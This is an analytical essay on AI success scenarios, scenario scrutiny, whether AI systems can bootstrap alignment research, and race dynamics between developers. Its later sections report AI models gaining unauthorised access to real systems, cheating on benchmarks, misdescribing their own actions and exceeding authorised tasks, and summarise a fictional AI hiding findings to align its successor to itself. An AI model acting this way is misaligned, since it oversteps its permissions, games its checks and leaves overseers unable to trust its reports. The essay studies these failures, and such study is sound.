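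The aligned systems then help address the risk that someone else may build a dangerous one. Karnofsky offers three ways they could succeed. Researchers might find a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts. They might demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict standards. Or AI might become so good at finding and repairing security holes that even very capable systems can be contained. Any of these could leave misaligned systems rare and outnumbered.

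He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover in such a world at more than 10%, and granted that critics who found his picture vague and wishful might be right. His scenario depends on luck rather than on people making specified choices, which makes it useful as an argument against despair but less useful as guidance than a plan would be. It does suggest that many modest improvements could each help a little.

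The two stories differ mainly in whether people can tell good behaviour from behaviour that only looks good. Nearcasting can't establish whether they will be able to, but comparing the stories shows how much the outcome depends on it.

Nearcasts also go out of date. In 2023 Karnofsky was reassured that the best models learned mostly by predicting text and only a little by reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). He guessed that this would get worse, and it has, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train models that reason and act. He wanted people to repeat the exercise and learn from how their answers changed. One reader doubted that nearcasting deserved a name modelled on "nowcasting", whose practitioners can check their estimates against results. Repeating a nearcast shows how an author's advice has changed, but not whether the earlier advice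 was right.

An author who assumes the world stays as it is today also misses whatever changes before transformative AI arrives. Voters may turn against the technology, or companies may become far richer and more powerful than any company is now. Karnofsky recognised a version of this problem. If the world looks like today's and transformative AI is a year away, the transition has to be extremely fast, and he expected the real one to be less abrupt.

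### Combining uncertainties

Governments usually want several scenarios instead of one. Their analysts list the most important uncertainties, give each a few possible values, and combine them.

The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as variables are added, as Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, explains. Three possible arrival times for AGI and three levels of alignment difficulty make nine scenarios, which a person can consider one by one. A study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield had enough variables to make 486 scenarios. They mostly considered the variables one at a time, which is manageable but hides interactions between them. For example, a late arrival of AGI may look better than an early one, but an early arrival might be better if alignment is easy. Kilian and colleagues had 14 variables, which made 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts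 and used a computer to find four clusters, so their scenarios are no more reliable than the experts' forecasts.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses six uncertainties: AI capability, how widely its development and use are distributed, security, adoption, worker displacement, and global cooperation. The method dates from a 2023 exercise that involved more than 70 experts and used five uncertainties. Combining two extremes of each gave 32 possible scenarios. The team removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the team separated worker displacement from adoption, since people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it, and rewrote the scenarios.

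One of the five scenarios, Augmented Growth, is entirely new. The team added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In it, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030, but people still supervise most of the work, many new jobs appear, and the economy booms. Transformation Economy has the same level of AI capability but turns out much worse, with unemployment at recession levels and most of the profits going abroad. The scores below run from 1 to 5, and a high score is not always good.

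| Uncertainty | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 3 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 4 |
| Adoption | 4 | 5 |
| Labour displacement | 2 | 4 |
| Global cooperation | 5 | 1 |

This comparison is the most useful in the set for anyone interested in good outcomes, because the AI's capability can't explain the difference. Some of the difference comes from decisions, such as the agreement among allies on safety standards. Less encouragingly, some comes from dangerous accidents that have pushed people to take safety seriously, and from a compute shortage that has slowed automation enough for workers to adapt. Even in this scenario, the jobs may not last and some countries may be evading the standards.

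The Government Office for Science leaves any UK government response out of its scenarios so that officials can test their own policies against them. This is sensible for a testing tool, but it means that even the most favourable scenario doesn't show what Britain could achieve with government action. The office itself says that better futures are possible with the right intervention.

The Centre for Future Generations built its set in a similar way between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important and reasonably independent, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries or regions have a binding safety agreement. Each factor was either present or absent, which gave 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten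 stories. Twenty experts from outside industry commented on drafts before the team settled on its five main scenarios.

Scenario builders can lose good outcomes when they choose which scenarios to keep. The team left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It thought stories about misuse were more relevant to policymakers, though it did not consider such worlds unlikely. That choice is reasonable for an exercise meant to warn, but someone who counted the good and bad endings to judge how hopeful to be would partly be measuring the team's priorities. Neither this set nor the British one assigns probabilities to its scenarios.

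In "A bright winter", one of the happier endings in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a company makes a huge final attempt to train a much better model, and the result disappoints. Investors pull out, but people get time to adapt, useful tools spread, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary part of life. In the scenario's other ending, the attempt succeeds, and a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research collective breaks the model's safeguards, unrestricted versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of attacks. The good ending depends on a technical failure that nobody chose, and it looks less likely than it did in 2025. In the scenario, progress levels off by late 2026, but the Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026 leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time.

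Sets of scenarios are therefore more useful for testing plans than for devising them. A government can use them to check whether its policy depends on slow AI progress, but they rarely describe how to get from a bad scenario to a good one.

### Scenario scrutiny

Convergence Analysis suggests three tests for a success story, which it calls a "theory of victory". The story should be plausible, it should help people decide what to do, and the safety it achieves should last. A scenario that ends with low but constant risk fails the last test because it only postpones the problem. If the risk of an existential catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

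The AI Futures Project offers a more demanding test of policies, called scenario scrutiny. Someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible, concrete scenario in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. If an actor could do better by changing course, the writer should either let it do so or explain why it doesn't. Leaders sometimes act against their interests because they are ignorant or fail to coordinate, but the scenario should then include that reason.

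Writing a scenario can show that a proposal has little content. Someone who supports "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may discover, when they have to write down which countries vote and on what, that they like the idea of democracy but have no specific plan. The AI Futures Project calls such phrases applause lights. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. For example, governments might plan to retrain people whom AGI replaces because past automation created new jobs. Someone writing this scenario has to name the new jobs, explain why there are enough of them, and say how long it takes AI researchers to build robots that can do those jobs too.

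Another common fault is stopping too soon. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the essayist Gwern asks "Then what?" If China responds with a crash programme and is a year behind, the United States has to decide how to use that year. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, offer China a licence, or enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. These policies are very different, and the goal of winning the race doesn't determine which one to follow.

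The equilibrium question is meant to catch scenarios in which actors behave well for no reason. For example, someone who proposes an international safety agreement may forget that the signatories were racing beforehand and probably still want to win. Readers can also test a scenario by changing one assumption at a time. They might suppose that alignment is much harder than expected, that the head of the company secretly wants to be a dictator, or that progress is slow enough for China to build its own supply of chips.

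The AI Futures Project found one of its own mistakes in this way. While writing the scenario that became Plan A, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then realised that a robust agreement would be far harder without verification technology, much of which didn't exist. So they revised an earlier part of the story to include an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", a crash programme modelled on the American effort to produce Covid vaccines. The change also affected the policies they recommend today. This is the best evidence that the method can improve a plan, though it is a single case reported by the method's inventors. The team was also backcasting briefly, working back from the agreement to what it required, within a story otherwise written forwards.

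A proposal can also be sound and still miss the main problem. The project's example is legal liability for harm caused by AI, applied to the scenario in *AI 2027*. The leading American company, OpenBrain, is using a system called Agent-4 to do its research 50 times faster, but doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of its AI if it continues, but it loses the race if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects either danger.

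This example depends on which world the author chooses. Someone who mainly fears criminals misusing AI could write a scenario in which courts survive and liability makes companies more careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and also that liability might be a useful part of a larger package. For a modest policy, it suggests that authors start with their default scenario, look for a version in which the policy matters, and then ask how likely that version is and how much of the original story they had to change.

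Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The project compares a scenario to the blueprint and cost estimates in a construction bid. A client is right to demand them but doesn't have to hire the builder. The project also acknowledges several drawbacks. A story can't easily include probabilities or show which details are important, so critics may waste time on the ones that aren't. Scenarios take longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for busy officials. Writers may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. Worst of all, they may become attached to one future that was never very likely. The project's remedies are footnotes, short summaries, outside reviewers and more scenarios with different starting points.

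One reader of the proposal thought the equilibrium question was useless for governments whose leaders act on ego or whim. The reader argued that a televised insult from Xi Jinping wouldn't change American interests but could change American policy. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a country as a perfectly rational player. It doesn't make the question useless, since a writer can include the president's temper among the causes, but a scenario that is in equilibrium on paper may still collapse if someone acts in anger.

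### A worked example

Take the proposal that the leading company will use its lead to make its AI safe, and suppose that the lead is six months.

The company then stops training more capable models and moves researchers and compute to alignment. This situation is not an equilibrium, because the company could earn more by releasing a stronger model, and its investors know this. The chief executive resists them, which is a *stipulated choice*. The six-month lead is a *load-bearing assumption*, because a company that has misjudged its rival may already be behind while it waits.

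When the rival hears about the delay, it keeps working, and it could also steal the leader's model, which would end the lead overnight. The plan therefore works only if the leader's security holds against a determined thief, perhaps one backed by a government, which is another *load-bearing assumption*. The leader can improve its chances by spending heavily on security in advance, but that money could have bought more compute, so the spending is a *stipulated choice*.

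Five months later, the new system passes every safety test, but the researchers can't tell whether it is aligned or has learned what the tests check for. What happens next depends on the researchers reporting their doubts and the managers listening. This is a *stipulated choice*, because everyone at the company would benefit from treating the result as good news. The story also assumes that six months is long enough to resolve those doubts. This is its most worrying *load-bearing assumption*, because no decision by the company can make it true.

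Now suppose the work succeeds. A month later, the rival finishes an equally powerful system without having done any of this work, so one system is safe and the other may not be. The leader can share its methods, though this means giving trade secrets to a competitor. Sharing them is a *stipulated choice*. The rival will use the methods only if they are cheap and work on its own models, which is a *load-bearing assumption*. The leader may also be tempted to use its obedient AI to disable the rival instead, and perhaps to escape government control as well. Its decision not to do so is another *stipulated choice*, and the one outsiders have most reason to doubt.

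As with verification, the fix belongs earlier in the scenario. Before any company has a large lead, the leading companies could agree to share safety methods, and a government could set security standards and decide who may inspect the most capable systems. The author would then have to ask why the companies would agree to share.

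## What the scenarios assume about alignment

Anyone who writes a best-case scenario has to assume something about how long alignment will take, because a company can't control that even if it uses a six-month lead to work on safety. The writer can assume that alignment turns out to be easy, that it is hard but the first powerful systems happen to be safe anyway, that people solve a hard problem in time, or that AI systems that are themselves trustworthy enough solve it for them.

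The assumption about alignment affects the rest of the scenario. If alignment is easy, the author can concentrate on politics. If it is hard and people have to solve it, someone has to give them time to do so. If AI systems are going to solve it, someone has to know which systems to trust.

A set of six success stories from June 2022 covers most of these possibilities. It was a response to Karnofsky's complaint that nobody had described a realistic best case. Each story is only a few paragraphs long, and the writers thought several unlikely. The stories are now partly a record of what informed people expected before the current generation of AI.

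### Easy alignment and good luck

In the scenario where alignment is easy, AI systems understand human values better as they improve, and they don't develop a strong tendency to seek influence. When something malfunctions, researchers can look inside the model and see why.

The writers supported this with analogies. Parents usually protect their children, elected governments often serve their citizens, and companies often serve their customers. Parental care took millions of years to evolve and democracies took centuries to build, but the main mechanism in each case is simple. The writers hoped that alignment might also have a simple mechanism, but they doubted it, because the analogies are weak and exceptions matter more with AI. Markets fail fairly often without lasting catastrophe, whereas a single misaligned system could be disastrous.

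A reader noted that the story leaves out who controls the aligned system and what they do with it. The writers agreed and said they had omitted such problems to save space.

In the story about luck, alignment research produces no breakthrough, but the first transformative system happens to infer its operators' intentions fairly well and mostly acts in ways they would endorse. Safety researchers persuade the operators to use it to develop reliable alignment methods for later systems. The methods are cheap, so most developers adopt them voluntarily, and governments and companies make the rest use them. The writers thought this unlikely because the first system must be safe and somebody must also stop everyone else from deploying an unsafe one.

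Another difficulty is that the operators would have to know they had been lucky. Karnofsky's "Success without dignity" has the same difficulty.

### People solve a hard problem in time

Four of the 2022 stories treat alignment as hard and look for a way to give researchers time or make developers careful.

One scenario relies on many partial safety measures. Several international companies have deployed powerful AI, and governments have made safety a priority. The companies test their models against large alignment benchmarks and employ red teams, which attack a system to find its failures. Engineers have built off switches into the software and hardware. Occasionally a model fools several tests, but never all of them. This works only if the safety measures improve faster than the models' ability to get around them. The writers considered this scenario more plausible than one in which alignment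 is easy, though they worried that several AIs might cooperate to defeat the tests.

Another is the stock market crash described earlier. After the crash, companies are allowed to use AI above a certain capability level only within a global framework and after intensive vetting. Money and talent move into alignment research. The writers modelled this on nuclear power, which countries use less than they might have because of a few accidents. They thought governments would find AI harder to restrict because it is so useful and so difficult to define.

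The remaining two scenarios depend on governments. In one, the United States and China conclude from lethal failures and autonomous weapons that hasty or secret development is too dangerous. They set up inspections like those for nuclear material, which continue until international research projects succeed. In the other, transformative AI needs more compute than any company can afford, so governments take over its development. The largest national project gets far enough ahead to spend heavily on alignment, and it persuades other countries to give up their own projects in return for access to its technology.

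All four stories cover in detail where the extra time for alignment research comes from, but include almost nothing about how researchers use it. This omission is serious because ten years are much better than one if alignment mainly requires patient testing, but the extra nine may achieve little if it requires an idea that nobody is close to having. Plan A, which includes a pause for alignment research, also relies on extra time being useful.

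### What makes the stories more or less likely

The 2022 writers also listed the variables that affect several stories. The most important for alignment is the *alignment tax*, the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Developers who care mostly about profit and only a little about alignment will adopt safety methods when the tax is small. The tax could be negative if aligned systems also worked better.

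Timelines (when transformative AI arrives) and the speed of takeoff (how long it then takes to reach superintelligence, with a year or less counting as fast) determine how much time anyone has. Cooperation between companies and countries affects whether they share safety methods or stop a risky project when they learn of a danger. The type of actor matters because companies respond mainly to profit, while governments care more about the balance of power. The number of actors matters because five developers can reach an agreement more easily than a hundred. Other factors are differences in power between the actors, the kind of technical solution that works, how important people think AI is, and how well they understand its dangers. Seeing AI as important has mixed effects, since governments that take it seriously may also take more risks to get it.

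They called the things people could do to help *catalysts*, and matched them to the stories.

| Story | Assumption about alignment | Main catalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | Easy | Fast technical progress |
| Many measures together | Hard, but people keep up | Benchmarks, red teams, auditors, warning thresholds, whistleblower protection, transparency rules |
| Accident and regulation | Hard, but people get more time | Lobbying, publicity, a larger research field, auditors, benchmarks |
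| Alignment by chance | Hard, but the first system is safe | Treaties, domestic laws, support for the safer kinds of AI |
| US-China cooperation | Hard, but people get more time | Treaties, control of compute, diplomacy |
| National "Apollo" project | Hard, but the leader can afford caution | Diplomacy, security clearances, red teams, domestic laws |

Many of the catalysts have drawbacks. A country can change its own laws quickly, but may relax them to help its companies. Sharing the profits from AI could make countries more willing to cooperate, or less willing to pay for safety. Private auditors can move faster than governments but depend on the firms they inspect. Publicity puts pressure on politicians but also spreads misinformation. If the subject is left to experts, it may be neglected, as pandemic planning was before Covid.

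### Five jobs for an aligned AI

An older classification, from 2019, is based on the job the AI does. A *sovereign singleton* acts on its own understanding of human values, prevents anyone from building a rival, and sets up a good future. A *pivotal tool* carries out one limited but decisive task and then waits for instructions. A *corrigible contender* follows its users' current wishes, accepts correction, and competes with other AIs for resources and influence. An *interim quality-of-life improver* is a fairly safe, limited system that cures diseases and solves technical problems while governments hold back anything more powerful. A *research assistant* helps a leading project increase its lead or make one of the other four kinds of system safe.

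The classification compares these by how much the AI does on its own, how hard it is to make safe, and how far the outcome depends on the people in charge. Its other criteria are how large a lead the developers need, whether they can give up capability for safety, whether the world has to coordinate, and whether access to the AI must be restricted.

No type does well on everything. The sovereign is extremely hard to build safely, but once it works, it depends least on its operators' wisdom. The pivotal tool is easier to align, but whoever chooses its task could choose badly. The contender needs no lead, but its developers can't give up much capability because they have to compete. The quality-of-life improver can be slow and weak, but only if the major powers agree to hold back all other AI. The research assistant is comparatively easy to align, but it is only a step towards another success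 story.

### How the old stories have aged

The "Apollo" story has been the least accurate so far. Private companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, could afford the compute after all, and they build the most capable systems of 2026. They sell competing products to many users, so their models resemble contenders more than sovereigns or pivotal tools.

Much of the testing in the many-measures story now exists, but it has not worked as the writers imagined. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company found three of the incidents afterwards by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed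 the fourth, which the company found in August before widening the search to about 481 million transcripts. In the 2022 story, a red team catches whatever the benchmarks miss, but nobody caught the behaviour in these incidents until it had affected real systems.

A reader of the accident story had predicted that governments would respond to an accident by patching the weakness it revealed. Anthropic's own first response was partly a patch of this kind, because it added tests that reproduce the incidents. But Anthropic also said that other gaps probably remained, and it supported slower development.

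AI systems already do some alignment research, well before anyone claims that they have transformed the world, whereas in the lucky story an AI helps only after it has become transformative. The old hope that AI will help with alignment can therefore be examined in more detail now.

### The bootstrapping argument

The hope is that people won't have to align superintelligence themselves. They only have to align a system of roughly human ability, which then helps to align a somewhat better one, and so on. The argument has four premises:

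1. AI systems of about human ability can do alignment research.
2. They are aligned enough to do it in good faith.
3. People can check the results.
4. The methods carry over to more capable systems.

If all four premises are true, the problem becomes much smaller, because nobody today has to know how to control something far more intelligent than a person. But the argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, able researchers who act in bad faith are dangerous, and honest ones are little help if their methods stop working on the next model.

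### Can AI systems do alignment research?

There is good evidence that AI systems can do some alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that made models less prone to failures such as political bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. According to *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the available performance gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23% in seven.

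In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the most detailed study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, and jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and saw the score before trying again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

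For each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A method that raised a model's score from 40% to 85% closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on any single benchmark. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. They also improved on the original model in all ten cases when tested on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

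For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this and suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people then refine those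 methods.

A more basic objection is that people had already done much of the hard thinking before the study began, by noticing each failure, defining it and building several tests for it. The agents would have nothing to work on if nobody had recognised the failure. They mostly improved on known methods, and 98% of their proposals for addressing sycophancy used the same published technique.

One reply is that much of alignment research is slow trial and error, so automating that part would free people for the rest. Agents can also be more original when researchers require it. When a judge rejected familiar ideas, the novelty score of the winning sycophancy method rose from 39 to 64, while the human ideas scored 36. But the judge was a language model, and the more novel method did worse in a later audit.

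Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, its September model, says that the model is still far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and reports no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of development. So the premise is true of well-defined problems but unproven for the whole job.

### Will they do it in good faith?

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent retrained an identical model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods in the final results came from cheating.

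That rate is low, but it includes only detected cheating, and the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research. A system working against its developers would have good reason to behave well on small tasks like these and wait for a project that mattered. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

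Defenders of bootstrapping can reply that good faith doesn't require perfection. Human researchers also cut corners, and science still works if their errors aren't all biased in the same direction. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task or tried to evade oversight. Developers can also get useful work from systems they don't fully trust by containing and monitoring them.

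The incidents do suggest a problem that can arise without a hidden goal. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task) and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on). Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't. A researcher who explains away inconvenient evidence, even a sincere one, is badly suited to deciding whether an AI system is safe.

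Newer Claude models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best result so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers roughly 2,000 scenarios according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Opus 5.5 was also much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside its instructions.

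The rest of the record is more mixed. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison. Anthropic had already raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after the incidents. It kept that rating for Opus 5.5 despite the better audit.

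The newest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), which describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data, and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents, with minimal effects so far.

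OpenAI's experience shows that newer models don't always behave better. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and it went beyond its authorised task without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse on two safety evaluations that OpenAI did not name.

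Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI finds it hard to train a model to push through obstacles while still stopping at limits. This is awkward for bootstrapping, because an automated researcher needs persistence, but its reports are of little use if it misdescribes what it did. But OpenAI noticed the problem before release and acted on it, and the argument depends on developers doing so.

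An automated laboratory would also contain many agents, and agents that behave well alone may not behave well in a group. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

### Can people check the results?

If people could reliably recognise good alignment research, they would need much less trust in whoever produced it. Checking a result is often easier than finding it, and Chen and colleagues designed their study around this. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, so it could not invent a justification later. A separate program scored the trained model and kept the final benchmark hidden. The researchers then tested the winning methods in new situations using Petri, an automated tool that converses with a model and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The treated models did better than the untreated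 ones in almost every comparison.

Even here, the checks were less strict than Anthropic suggests when it says that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the mathematics score fell by 10 points in the case of reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The methods still passed because the test was so small that only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points would reliably have disqualified them. Chen and colleagues say in their appendix that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that nothing changed.

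A more serious difficulty arises when no benchmark exists. Suppose an AI system proposes a theory of why a future model will remain honest once it is more capable than its supervisors. People would have to judge the argument themselves and might miss a subtle mistake. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and co-authors, who argue that automated research is most dangerous on tasks of this kind, because flawed human judgement lets errors through. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues chose to work on measurable failures, so their success does not answer the objection.

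It is also hard to check whether the researcher is aligned. After the first three incidents, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of alignment. Outside evaluators don't yet solve this problem. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined Opus 5.5 before release but assessed only its effect on AI research, not its alignment.

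The best reply is that checks can improve. Developers can turn each incident into a new test, as Anthropic did, and can build tests from several sources so that a method can't succeed by exploiting one of them. In the August study, agents' improvements generalised when they optimised several benchmarks but not when they optimised only one. But more capable systems may fail in new ways, and tests built from past failures will catch those only by luck.

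### Will the methods carry over?

In the August study, methods that the agents developed on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. After a week of work, agents also reduced all ten failures together on two much larger open models. In all these cases, however, the agents were more capable than the models they were fixing. Bootstrapping eventually needs agents that can fix models more capable than themselves.

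Chen and colleagues therefore asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples, whereas one published procedure for an open model used roughly 300,000.

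This is the closest anyone has come to testing the argument directly, and the result is encouraging. But the difference in ability was tiny, at 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 also optimised its methods against Petri, which the researchers then used to measure its success. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

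A supporter of bootstrapping can answer that each model only has to align its immediate successor, which is only slightly more intelligent. Whether a long series of such steps is safe depends on what happens to the flaws that nobody has noticed. As an invented example, suppose that half of these flaws pass from each model to the next, and that training adds one new flaw each time. Starting from ten, the number falls to six, then four, then three, and approaches two. If all of them pass on, the number instead rises by one with each model. The real rates would be hard to measure, because the flaws that matter here are the ones that tests miss.

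The steps also have to happen at the right speed. In the August study, agents could try hundreds of methods because each took only half an hour of training. Failures that appear during days of independent work will take much longer to reproduce and fix. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A developer would then have to hold back each new model until alignment caught up, even if its competitors did not hold back theirs.

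## What the scenarios assume about cooperation between companies and states

Scenario writers usually make extra time for alignment in one of four ways: a leading company uses its lead to work on safety, several companies slow down together, one state regulates its own industry before others do, or rival states make an agreement that each can verify. A scenario can combine these, but each requires a company or state to give up an advantage that others might keep.

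### Why rivals keep racing

Suppose that two developers can each either race or slow down for safety. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it wins and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing ends in catastrophe with probability p, so a racer's expected payoff is multiplied by (1 − p). The numbers are arbitrary, but their order is plausible.

| | B slows | B races |
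|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4(1 − p) |
| **A races** | A gets 4(1 − p), B gets 0 | Each gets 2(1 − p) |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4(1 − p) by racing, so slowing is better when p is above 25%. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2(1 − p) by racing, so racing is better unless catastrophe is certain. With p at 40%, A does better to slow if B slows (3 against 2.4) but to race if B races (1.2 against 0). Two developers who both want to slow down may therefore race because each expects the other to.

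A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will slow down with probability q, slowing is worth 3q to A on average, and racing is worth (1 − p)(2 + 2q). Slowing is better when

q > 2(1 − p) ÷ (1 + 2p).

A has to be more than 87.5% sure of B if p is 30%, more than 50% sure if p is 50%, and more than 25% sure if p is 70%. Verification can give A this confidence.

Verification can also help when p is below 25%, even though A would then prefer to cheat on a partner that slows down. It works only if inspectors catch the cheating early enough for B to start racing again before A has won. A can then no longer get 4 and has to choose between 3 for keeping the agreement and 2(1 − p) for a race, so it should keep the agreement however small it thinks the risk is.

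Without verification, disagreement about p is enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose A puts the risk at 40% and B puts it at 10%. B expects 3.6 from racing if A slows and 1.8 if A also races, so it races either way. A can work this out and races too. By their own estimates, A then gets 1.2 and B gets 1.8, though both would rather have 3. A could try to persuade B that the risk is higher, but B has reason to suspect a competitor of exaggerating.

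The example is too pessimistic in assuming that losing is as bad as a catastrophe and that one developer's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. Suppose instead that losing is worth 1, that a catastrophe ruins both developers, and that the risk is 60% if both race but only 10% if one does, because a developer without a competitor has time to be careful. If B races, A gets 0.9 by slowing down and 0.8 by racing too. These assumptions fit two American companies better than they fit the United States and China.

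### A leader spends its lead

A company that is far enough ahead can slow down without its competitors' consent and still win. To do so, it needs evidence that its own system is dangerous, and it also needs managers or overseers who will act on that evidence.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American company OpenBrain still has its two-month lead over its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, when the press learns that Agent-4 may be misaligned. The public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, a result that two members could have reversed by switching their votes.

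OpenBrain cuts the channel through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question the isolated copies about their past work and get contradictory answers. Agent-4 turns out to have largely solved the problem of reading an AI's internal workings, and to have hidden this so that it could align its successor to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but its overseers can see what it is thinking.

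By December 2027 OpenBrain has lost its lead, but the president has used emergency economic powers to shut down the five next-best American projects and sell OpenBrain most of their chips. It now has half of the world's AI compute, five times as much as DeepCent. China fears that it can't catch up, wants both countries to slow down, and considers going to war if America refuses. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement, but neither government wants to be seen giving in, so they do nothing.

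In January, researchers use what they learned from reading Safer-1's thoughts to train an aligned successor. The next model, Safer-3, suggests a deal with China as one option, but the president decides to try to win outright. Safer-4, a superintelligence, follows in April 2028. Some of the researchers beg for more time, because AI systems wrote most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe, but DeepCent is too close behind.

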